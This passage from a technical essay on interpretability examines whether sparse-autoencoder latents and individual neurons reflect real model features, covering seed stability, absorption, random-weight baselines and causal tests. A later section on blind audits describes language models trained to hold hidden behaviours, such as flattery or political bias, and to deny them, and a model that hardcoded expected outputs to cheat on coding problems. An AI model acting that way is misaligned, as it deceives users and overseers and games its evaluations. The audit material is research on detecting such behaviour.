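3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller.
4. Merge two blocks if each still carries much information about the other, and continue.

In a toy network with 40 features in two exclusive groups, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then tried it on GPT-2, using five pieces of information whose role earlier research had established, such as the identity of the previous word. They swapped the contents of one subspace at a time and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random subspaces. The 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these same tests, so it is probably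 somewhat optimistic.

For one occurrence of the word "a", four of the subspaces encoded the word itself, the previous word, its position in the text and the general topic. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace affected whether the model answered from memory that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and another affected whether it copied the false answer "Literature" from the prompt. The method found both without either being specified in advance. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) also describes concepts as regions instead of directions, but its method starts from labelled examples, so it can't find unforeseen concepts.

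Huang and Hahn's blocks start at 32 dimensions, which is probably too coarse for a variable with only a few values. The method also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. To interpret a subspace, people read a set of inputs that have similar activations in it and look for what they share, so this method has the naming problem too. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation. Huang and Hahn suggest that the rotation may need more training, or that the model may use abstract variables that are hard to recognise from its inputs.

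## Whether dictionary features belong to the model

An autoencoder trained on a network's activations always produces a list of directions, and some of them usually look meaningful. A latent that responds to percent signs, for example, may exist because the network learned to represent percentages, because percent signs are common in the text, or because the autoencoder's training rewards directions of this kind.

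We can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a latent reflects the activations and not an accident of dictionary training, it should reappear when we retrain the autoencoder from a different random initialization. If it reflects what the network learned and not just the text, it should disappear when we replace the network's trained weights with random ones. A latent that passes both tests may still have no effect on the output, and we have to intervene on the activations to find out.

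### What a dictionary assumes

Writing an activation vector as a sum of a few directions assumes that a feature's strength is a distance along a line, that few features are active at once, and that each feature has one direction. An autoencoder trained on a network that violates these assumptions will still learn latents, but they may not match the network's features.

Linearity can fail if, for example, a network stores the number of objects in a picture as a distance along one direction, and a later layer responds only to exactly two. "Exactly two" is then a feature that affects the output. But a latent computed as max(0, *w·h* + *c*) cannot rise and then fall as the count goes from one to two to three, so no latent can respond to two alone.

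Position in a text violates the sparsity assumption, because every word has a position. A latent for position would always be active, so on every input it would either add to the sparsity penalty or take up one of the *k* places. Training may therefore split position into pieces such as "near the start", even if the network represents it as one continuous quantity.

The days of the week are the best-known example of a feature that has no single direction. Some language models arrange them in a circle. Paulo and Belrose (2025) suggest in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that autoencoders with different random starts may split such features in different ways. If day *d* lies at (cos 2π*d*/7, sin 2π*d*/7), a dictionary can store the circle as seven latents, one for each day, and rebuild every day exactly. But the list of latents doesn't show that Monday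 is next to Tuesday, or that adding three days is a rotation of about 154 degrees.

The problem gets worse if activations can fall between the days, as with "late on Tuesday night". With one latent active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents explain 94% of the squared length of points spread around the circle, and twelve explain 98%. The number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary. Their positions are a matter of chance, because rotating the whole set by half a step leaves the average error unchanged.

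Networks may store many features in groups whose members are mutually exclusive. In Huang and Hahn's toy network, each such group took up its own five-dimensional subspace.

### Training again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

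Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. The threshold of 0.7 leaves plenty of room for imperfect matches, so it doesn't explain the low overlap. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia's layer, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

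Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. The percent-sign latent did recur in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.75.

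In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar decoder direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights didn't have to match.

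Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of autoencoder on the same layer:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

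The network was the same in every row, so the differences in stability come from the autoencoders. The L1 version is by far the most reproducible but leaves the most variance unexplained. Longer training improves stability only to a limited extent, since about 8% of latents in the main top-k setting still almost never reappeared with 10 billion tokens.

These unstable latents, many of which responded to fragments of words, had little effect on average. Switching them off damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. Their instability is therefore a smaller concern for someone describing the main part of what the network does than for someone looking for a rare trigger, because a feature with a tiny average effect can still control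 the output on the few inputs that contain it.

Individual unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but the main directions they spanned in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs well. The network may have a well-defined subspace that each autoencoder divides up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in unrestricted directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This supports the explanation, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it covers every unstable latent. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so we learn little about its contents from knowing that it recurs.

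An investigator can partly compensate by training several autoencoders and pooling their latents. A latent with a 25% chance of appearing in one run has a 76% chance of appearing in at least one of five runs, and a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of ten. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the pooled latents that recurred most often. After brief tuning, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. For an open-ended search, it would be better to keep the rarer latents too and mark them as less certain.

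Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that standard sparse autoencoders are highly unstable, and report that small changes to the design and training improve both stability and reconstruction. But a stable dictionary can still be wrong. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, and in the three-colour example those directions would mix the colours.

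### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several more specific latents may replace a general one. A "punctuation" latent, for example, might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and brackets. This is called feature splitting. It makes it hard to say how many features a layer has, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary, which the investigator chose.

Absorption is more misleading. In the standard example, described by Paulo and Belrose, a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent may then fail to activate on "lion".

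The L1 penalty is enough to cause this. Let *f* be the direction for "starts with L" and *g* the direction for everything else about lions, both of length 1 and perpendicular. "Lamp" gives the activation *f*, and "lion" gives *f* + *g*. A dictionary with the directions *f* and *g* represents "lion" with two latents of strength 1, which add up to 2. A dictionary with *f* and (*f* + *g*)/√2 uses only one latent, of strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but the second has the lower penalty.

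The encoder can easily produce the code with the lower penalty. With encoder weights *f* − *g*, the general latent is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". With encoder weights √2*g*, the lion latent is 0 for "lamp" and 1.41 for "lion". Someone who reads the examples that activate the general latent might conclude that the network has a feature for "starts with L, except lion". Here, the exception comes entirely from the penalty, since the network stores *f* for both words.

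An unfamiliar latent with odd exceptions could arise in the same way. Before treating the exceptions as a discovery, an investigator should check which other latents are active on those inputs and whether their decoder directions overlap with the unfamiliar latent's. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their own autoencoders, but the available measure had mostly been used on a different part of the network.

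### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any latent found in it must come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes earlier research in which latents from randomly initialised transformers were about as interpretable as those from trained ones. The latents from the random transformers tended to respond to simple things such as a single token.

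GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and even before training, each token has its own vector of 768 numbers. Each position in a text contains one token, so the input already consists of many directions that occur one at a time, which suits a sparse autoencoder very well. If random layers preserve some of this structure, an autoencoder can find a percent-sign latent in a network that has learned nothing about percentages.

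Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic labels could still get high detection scores, so repeated training revealed a difference that the labels did not. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* similarly found that latents from random models were related to each other in very different ways from latents in trained models, although it compared them on only 40,000 tokens.

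Results from networks with random weights weaken the argument that if a latent has a clear label, the network must have learned it. This objection has much less force when the latent recurs across seeds, responds to many different wordings of an idea, and has no counterpart in the random network.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The top-k autoencoder with 64 active latents explained 89.2% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but it could still be missing many rare features, because they barely count towards this figure, just as they barely count in training. If a feature occurs at one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of a typical activation's variance when it does, it contributes 0.0005% of the total variance. The missing 10.8% could hold about 21,600 such features, which is more than the number of latents in the dictionary. This isn't an estimate of how many features are missing,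 since some of the missing variance may be noise or structure that isn't linear.

The effect on the network's output is often a better guide. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time at one layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao and colleagues' figure for GPT-4, a tenth, is of the same order. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an autoencoder at each one, which may make the predictions even worse.

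Leo Gao broadly agreed with Bushnaq's way of measuring the loss, but said researchers should also judge an autoencoder by how well they can explain when each latent activates. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. That seems right for finding individual features, since one real latent is a discovery even if the dictionary misses a thousand others. But failing to find a feature in the dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

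### Why a poor score on known concepts is not decisive

The clearest comparison with supervised methods is the December 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, described earlier, in which probes usually beat sparse autoencoders on known concepts. The probes' performance was stable while the correlation between two concepts in the training data was at most 0.5. It got worse beyond that, and at around 0.9 the probes no longer did better than the autoencoders. This is to be expected, since a probe for positive sentiment can do well by detecting scientific subject matter if the two nearly always occur together. One kind of autoencoder remained stable even when the concepts were perfectly correlated. It learns from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences in which some of the concepts change, so it needs suitable pairs.

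The study scored each dictionary by its best single latent for a concept, which penalizes dictionaries that split a concept across several latents. Mueller and colleagues could recover the concepts almost perfectly from all the latents together, and most latents were sensitive to only one concept, but it generally took about ten latents to capture a concept fully. Suppose half the sentences are in the past tense, and each of ten latents responds to a different tenth of those sentences. Together the latents identify the past tense perfectly, but each has a correlation of only 0.23 with it.

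An unnamed feature has no labels, so there is no probe to compare with. The dictionary needs to let an investigator find the feature without already knowing about it. Accuracy on tense is only weak evidence that it will, though a dictionary that splits tense into ten parts will probably split unfamiliar features too, and the investigator may then see only fragments.

A better test would extend the blind trial suggested earlier for planted marks. Researchers could train 20 networks, half of them to respond to an unusual property, such as a tag, a rare phrase or a combination of topics, and vary how common the property is and how strongly it acts. Analysts would search all 20 with equal time and computing power, using a dictionary, individual neurons, principal components or only the outputs. To beat guessing at the usual 5% level, an analyst would have to classify at least 15 of the 20 correctly.

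The last section described an automated search for the cause of a model's reward-exploiting habit. That search is close to this design, but it involved only one altered model. Planted features may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them is often narrow and strong.

### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

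In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, had been easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with newer architectural features, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. The level of detail therefore depends on the network's size, much as it depends on the size of a dictionary, but here the detail is a property of the network itself.

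Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which each neuron has two "poles", its positive activations and its negative ones. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the last group would contain some 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and it is a good place to look for unnamed features.

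The 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that has branched out. The connection makes sense given the neuron's history, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would struggle to say what "iy" and "do it yourself" have in common.

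Cammarata's colleagues then tested another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

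Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model then used each description to distinguish texts that activated the neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy. A label that is too broad can also pass this test, as "horse" could for a source-tag latent, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions are precise. Two other results are stronger evidence. Activations simulated from the descriptions restored 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neurons, and the agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

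In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study a neuron's output, which is what it adds to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer contributes. A given neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. They interpret that vector with the J-lens, which translates a direction into words. Anthropic computes the J-lens by averaging, over many positions in text, the derivatives that show how changes in a layer's activations affect later ones, so it is related to the average gradient.

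Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems, from its inputs alone, to respond to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention John.

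This is a good reason to look at outputs as well as inputs, for both latents and neurons. But the J-lens outputs words, so it is best at recognising contributions that words can describe. The 1% figure is therefore weaker evidence about neurons whose contribution no word describes.

### What clean neurons would mean for dictionaries

Even if most neurons are readable, the activations that dictionaries decompose may not be. The findings concern the hidden units of a transformer's MLP blocks, whereas many dictionaries, including those of Gerasimov and colleagues, describe the residual stream. In GPT-2, 36,864 of these neurons write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so their contributions must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition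 everywhere would cause too much interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the residual stream's individual coordinates are no more interpretable than random directions.

The neurons' 36,864 output vectors can serve as a dictionary of the residual stream. This dictionary needs no training, doesn't depend on a seed, and has directions that certainly belong to the model. It is incomplete because attention layers and the input tokens also write to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steer a model about as well as trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, which is close to the kind of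 search dictionaries are meant for.

However, neurons give much longer descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model therefore needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token, while a dictionary typically uses a few dozen latents. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the dictionary's description is less accurate, but a description with 286,000 neurons per token is too long for a person to read.

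The same study casts doubt on part of the evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one group of neurons that processes every token. If that group is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated Cammarata's labelling or tested whether this also happens in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

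testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the choice of prompts, since one aim of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron can look simple on ordinary text and do something else on text that nobody tried. Dictionaries are more exposed to this problem. Unfamiliar text can show that a neuron's label is wrong, but for a dictionary the choice of training text also determines which latents exist.

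The best evidence that dictionaries reflect something about the model comes from comparing their latents with the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied latents from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 without using activation data, and checked their conclusions by removing latents. The latents' roles changed with depth in ways that followed the model's design. For example, the pattern for latents with a clear meaning depended on whether the model used the same table of word vectors for input and output. This would be hard to explain if latents reflected only the text and the autoencoder. But Liu and Deng also argue that some latents have roles that come from the autoencoder's training objective, and that researchers are wrong to assume that every latent has a meaning.

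### Checks before trusting a latent

An investigator who has found an interesting latent can test most of these doubts without knowing what the latent means:

1. **Train again with several seeds and at least one other size.** Look for the latent's closest match in each run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose measure, the share of latents with any match above 0.7, and a stricter one that requires the encoder and decoder to agree. It ignores the sign of the cosine. For a single latent the sign should count, because latents with opposite directions respond to different inputs.
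2. **If no single latent recurs, look for a small group.** Measure how much of the latent's direction a handful of latents from another run can reproduce, and repeat the calculation for random directions. The group has to be small, because 768 independent latents can reproduce any direction in GPT-2.
3. **Repeat the training on a network with random weights.** The two networks don't share an activation space, so a cosine between their latents means nothing. Compare which inputs activate the latents instead. A percent-sign latent will probably have a counterpart in the random network.
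4. **Compare with neurons and principal components.** Give the same labelling program the same number of examples for each. If one neuron responds to the same inputs as the latent, the dictionary wasn't needed to find it. Principal components are worth including because *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that they gave more complete and clearer explanations than neurons did for AlexNet.
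5. **Put the reconstruction back into the network.** Record how much the predictions get worse, both overall and on the inputs that activate the latent. A good average can hide a large error on the few inputs of interest.

A latent that fails the seed test can still be a real feature that most runs miss, so it is worth keeping if it strongly affects the output. A latent that also appears in the random network needs better evidence, because its response may depend more on the text than on anything the network learned.

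## Testing and naming a feature nobody asked about

Reverse correlation produces a template, such as a bright patch in the corner of a classification image, and dictionary learning produces a latent. Both are candidate features that still need testing. Each assigns a number to every input (*w·x* for a template, the activation for a latent), so an investigator can test it before naming it. It's better to test first, because someone who has already called a latent "horse" will tend to look for horses.

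Suppose that the candidate tracks the source tag on the horse photographs, though nobody has noticed this yet. The tests would go as follows:

1. Predict the responses to new inputs. Compute the candidate's number for photographs that played no part in finding it, and check whether the horse score rises with it. If it doesn't, the candidate was probably a chance pattern, or it applies only to the kind of noise or text that produced it.
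2. Intervene. Blank out the pixels where the template is strong, or set the latent to zero, then add the same thing to inputs that lack it. If the predictions were good but the intervention changes nothing, the candidate may only accompany the real cause, or the system may have a backup.
3. Compare with controls. Do the same with templates computed from shuffled answers, or with random latents that are active about as often and as strongly. If these have equally large effects, the system is probably reacting to any disturbance of that size.
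4. Repeat the search with another kind of noise or another dictionary. If the candidate disappears, it may be an artefact of the first search, or the second search may be unable to reach it.
5. Describe the candidate, and test the description on new inputs too. If the description fails where the candidate passed, the words are wrong but the feature stands.

### Strong association, weak effect

A candidate that passes the first step can easily fail the second. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how closely their activations were associated with the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it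 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall figures agree with it. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe predicted this correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last position predicts no change for latents active earlier in the text.

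Guo and colleagues also prove that no better measure of association would solve the problem. Let *F*(*h*) be the model's output for activations *h*, and let *h*₁ be one of the observed activation vectors. Choose a direction *ζ* perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define a second model

*F*′(*h*) = *F*(*h*) + *ζ*·(*h* − *h*₁)

The added term is zero on every observed input, so the two models have the same outputs and the same correlations. But an intervention that moves the activations by *u* changes *F*′ by an extra *ζ·u*, which can have any size and either sign if *u* lies partly outside the observed variation. In their data, which had at most eleven prompts in each group, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside that variation. An investigator therefore has to intervene or compute a gradient to tell the models apart.

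Munigety's method has five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, intervening on them, testing them under changed conditions, and trying them out as monitors. The test case was GPT-2 completing sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". For ten latents that each responded to one name, Munigety measured selectivity and effect. Selectivity is the latent's average activation when that name is the right answer divided by its average when the name is the wrong one. Effect is how much the model's preference for the right name falls, in logits (the model's raw scores), when the latent is removed.

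| Latent for | Selectivity | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The two most selective latents have the smallest effects, and the correlation between selectivity and effect is −0.56. Munigety's text says the three most selective latents have the three smallest effects, but in the table Dan's latent, the least selective, has a smaller effect than Adam's, which is among the three most selective. With only ten latents, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and it shrinks to −0.24 without Sid and Eve. In the baseline for a later test, removing Sid's latent had an effect of 0.85, close to the average of 0.89. The data therefore support the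 claim that selectivity is a poor guide to effect better than the stronger claim that very selective latents have weak effects.

GPT-2 still got 98.4% of prompts right with fifteen name latents removed at once, so it must have other ways of finding the name. A small effect in step 2 may therefore mean that a feature has backups. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the latents stayed active and still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An investigator who wants to use a latent to change behaviour should therefore test the intervention on varied inputs, even if the latent detects its concept reliably.

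### When a repeat gives a different answer

Since a latent may have no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, comparing effects is more informative than comparing directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for networks that process images. It removes a latent from one dictionary, removes its best match from another, and compares the resulting changes in the network's output, *δ*₁ and *δ*₂:

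error = Σ‖*δ*₂ − *δ*₁‖² / Σ‖*δ*₁‖²

Both sums run over a set of images. A match whose effect has the same direction but half the size gets an error of 0.25, which just passes. If the match fails, the next step is to approximate the first latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary, and remove that sum instead. If this works, the second dictionary has the feature but spreads it over several latents.

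Repeating the search in a different model is a separate test, because two models can do a task equally well in different ways. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six pretrained vision networks and trained a small predictor on top of each to estimate how authentic 25 people had found AI-generated images. The best predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average ratings, and inconsistency among the raters limited the achievable correlation to about 0.82. They then made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. With a gradient-based method, maps from ten retrainings of the predictor on the same network had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, but maps from different networks agreed much less. When they measured influence by masking patches of the image, the correlations between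 networks were close to zero, apart from 0.35 for two closely related networks. The predictions from those two networks turned out to track image quality, and had almost no relation to authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality.

The high agreement within each network is less impressive because only the small predictor changed between retrainings. The networks' behaviour may also have differed more than their accuracy suggests, since two sets of predictions that each correlate at 0.63 with the same ratings could in principle correlate at −0.2 with each other. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, so the versions must have made partly different mistakes. Even so, an explanation that is stable in one network can't be used to explain another network, or people.

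### Hiding a feature for someone else to find

These checks can show that a candidate is real, but not how many features the search missed. The blind trials suggested earlier can measure that, because one team hides a feature and another looks for it without knowing what it is. They are the fairest measure of discovery, since the first team knows the right answer and the second team's expectations can't guide them to it.

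The simplest test of a dictionary is to train it on artificial activations built from known features and check whether it recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, then trained autoencoders with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Three common types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A top-k autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so recovery was possible in that version. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial features that tended to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. The typical cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that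 counted as recovery. Real activations may be easier or harder than these, but the results show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify four secret triggers in an image classifier. Each trigger was an everyday object that made the network give a particular wrong answer. For example, a spoon could make it answer "lawn mower". Contestants knew the wrong answers but not the objects. Two of the five entries identified all four objects, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. No entry used a sparse autoencoder.

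One of the two perfect entries searched a list of words related to the network's classes, generated by a language model, for concepts that affected this network but not a normal one. This is a success for working from a list, although the test suited that method because every hidden trigger had an ordinary name. The competition built on *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), where the triggers also included visual styles such as wood grain. With the best tool from that study, people picked the right trigger out of eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Styles were also hard to identify in the competition. Since a style is harder to put into words than an object such as a spoon, this is discouraging for unnamed features.

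The largest blind test of dictionary methods is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model without knowing what to look for, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

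The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. In one case study, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But with either of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

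Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected results. For this model, the autoencoder produced latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, so the poor overall result was partly due to the investigator and not only the autoencoder. The tool also showed the investigator only labels, and a language model had already discarded places in the text where the labels shared no common theme. A latent without a good label had little chance of helping, so the test shows how useful labelled latents are but gives little evidence about unlabelled ones.

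Planted behaviours are also imperfect targets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models, apparently smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only 7 passed, so a failed search on one of the other six might not be the searcher's fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that results can vary greatly with how the behaviour was trained in, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

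### Varying latents at random

An investigator can combine the two methods by using a dictionary's latents instead of pixels. They encode the activations for an input, add a random amount to each latent, and add the resulting change to the original activations, which preserves whatever the dictionary can't reconstruct. They then record the model's answers and regress them on the random amounts. Each latent's coefficient estimates its influence on this answer.

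As a hypothetical example, suppose yes and no answers are equally common. At 6.7 trials per dimension, 16,384 latents require about 110,000 trials, and 200 preselected latents require about 1,340. If no latent mattered, testing all 16,384 at the 5% level would give about 819 false positives, and testing the 200 about 10. Correcting for the number of tests raises the threshold to about 4.7 standard errors for the full dictionary and 3.7 for the 200.

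If the investigator instead switches each of the 200 latents on or off at random in each trial, 1,340 trials give an estimate of each latent's effect on the share of "yes" answers with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. A latent would then have to shift that share by about 10 points to pass the stricter threshold. The investigator has to preselect the latents using separate data, and gradients are a better basis for that choice than correlations, given Guo and colleagues' results.

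For small changes, the investigator needs fewer than 110,000 trials. A layer of GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions, so 16,384 latents can only move the activations within those 768. If the response is roughly linear, the investigator can estimate its slope *g* by adding noise directly to the activations. After about 5,100 trials, the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true slope. The coefficient of any latent is then *g·d*, where *d* is its direction. So two latents with nearly the same direction get nearly the same coefficient, and more trials won't show which better describes the feature.

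The closest published work varies a network's own parts instead of latents. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) disabled random sets of components and used regression to predict the margin by which the right answer beat the best wrong one. For a small image classifier with 2,306 filters, they ran 50,000 trials, or about 22 per filter, with 10% of the filters disabled each time. For a vision transformer divided into 82,944 components, they ran 200,000 trials, or only 2.4 per component, with 5% disabled each time. Numerical scores such as this margin need fewer trials than yes/no answers, though. The regression coefficients predicted the effects of new random combinations better than four alternative methods, including disabling one component at a time.

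Gao and colleagues removed latents one at a time from an autoencoder on GPT-2. Each removal had a fairly concentrated effect on the model's predictions. By their measure of spread, the effect covered 10% to 14% of the vocabulary, compared with 60% when they removed a single coordinate of the activations. But removing latents one at a time understates the importance of any that have backups, just as it does with phrases in a prompt. Munigety's experiment suggests that backups may be common.

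### Examples, effects and new words

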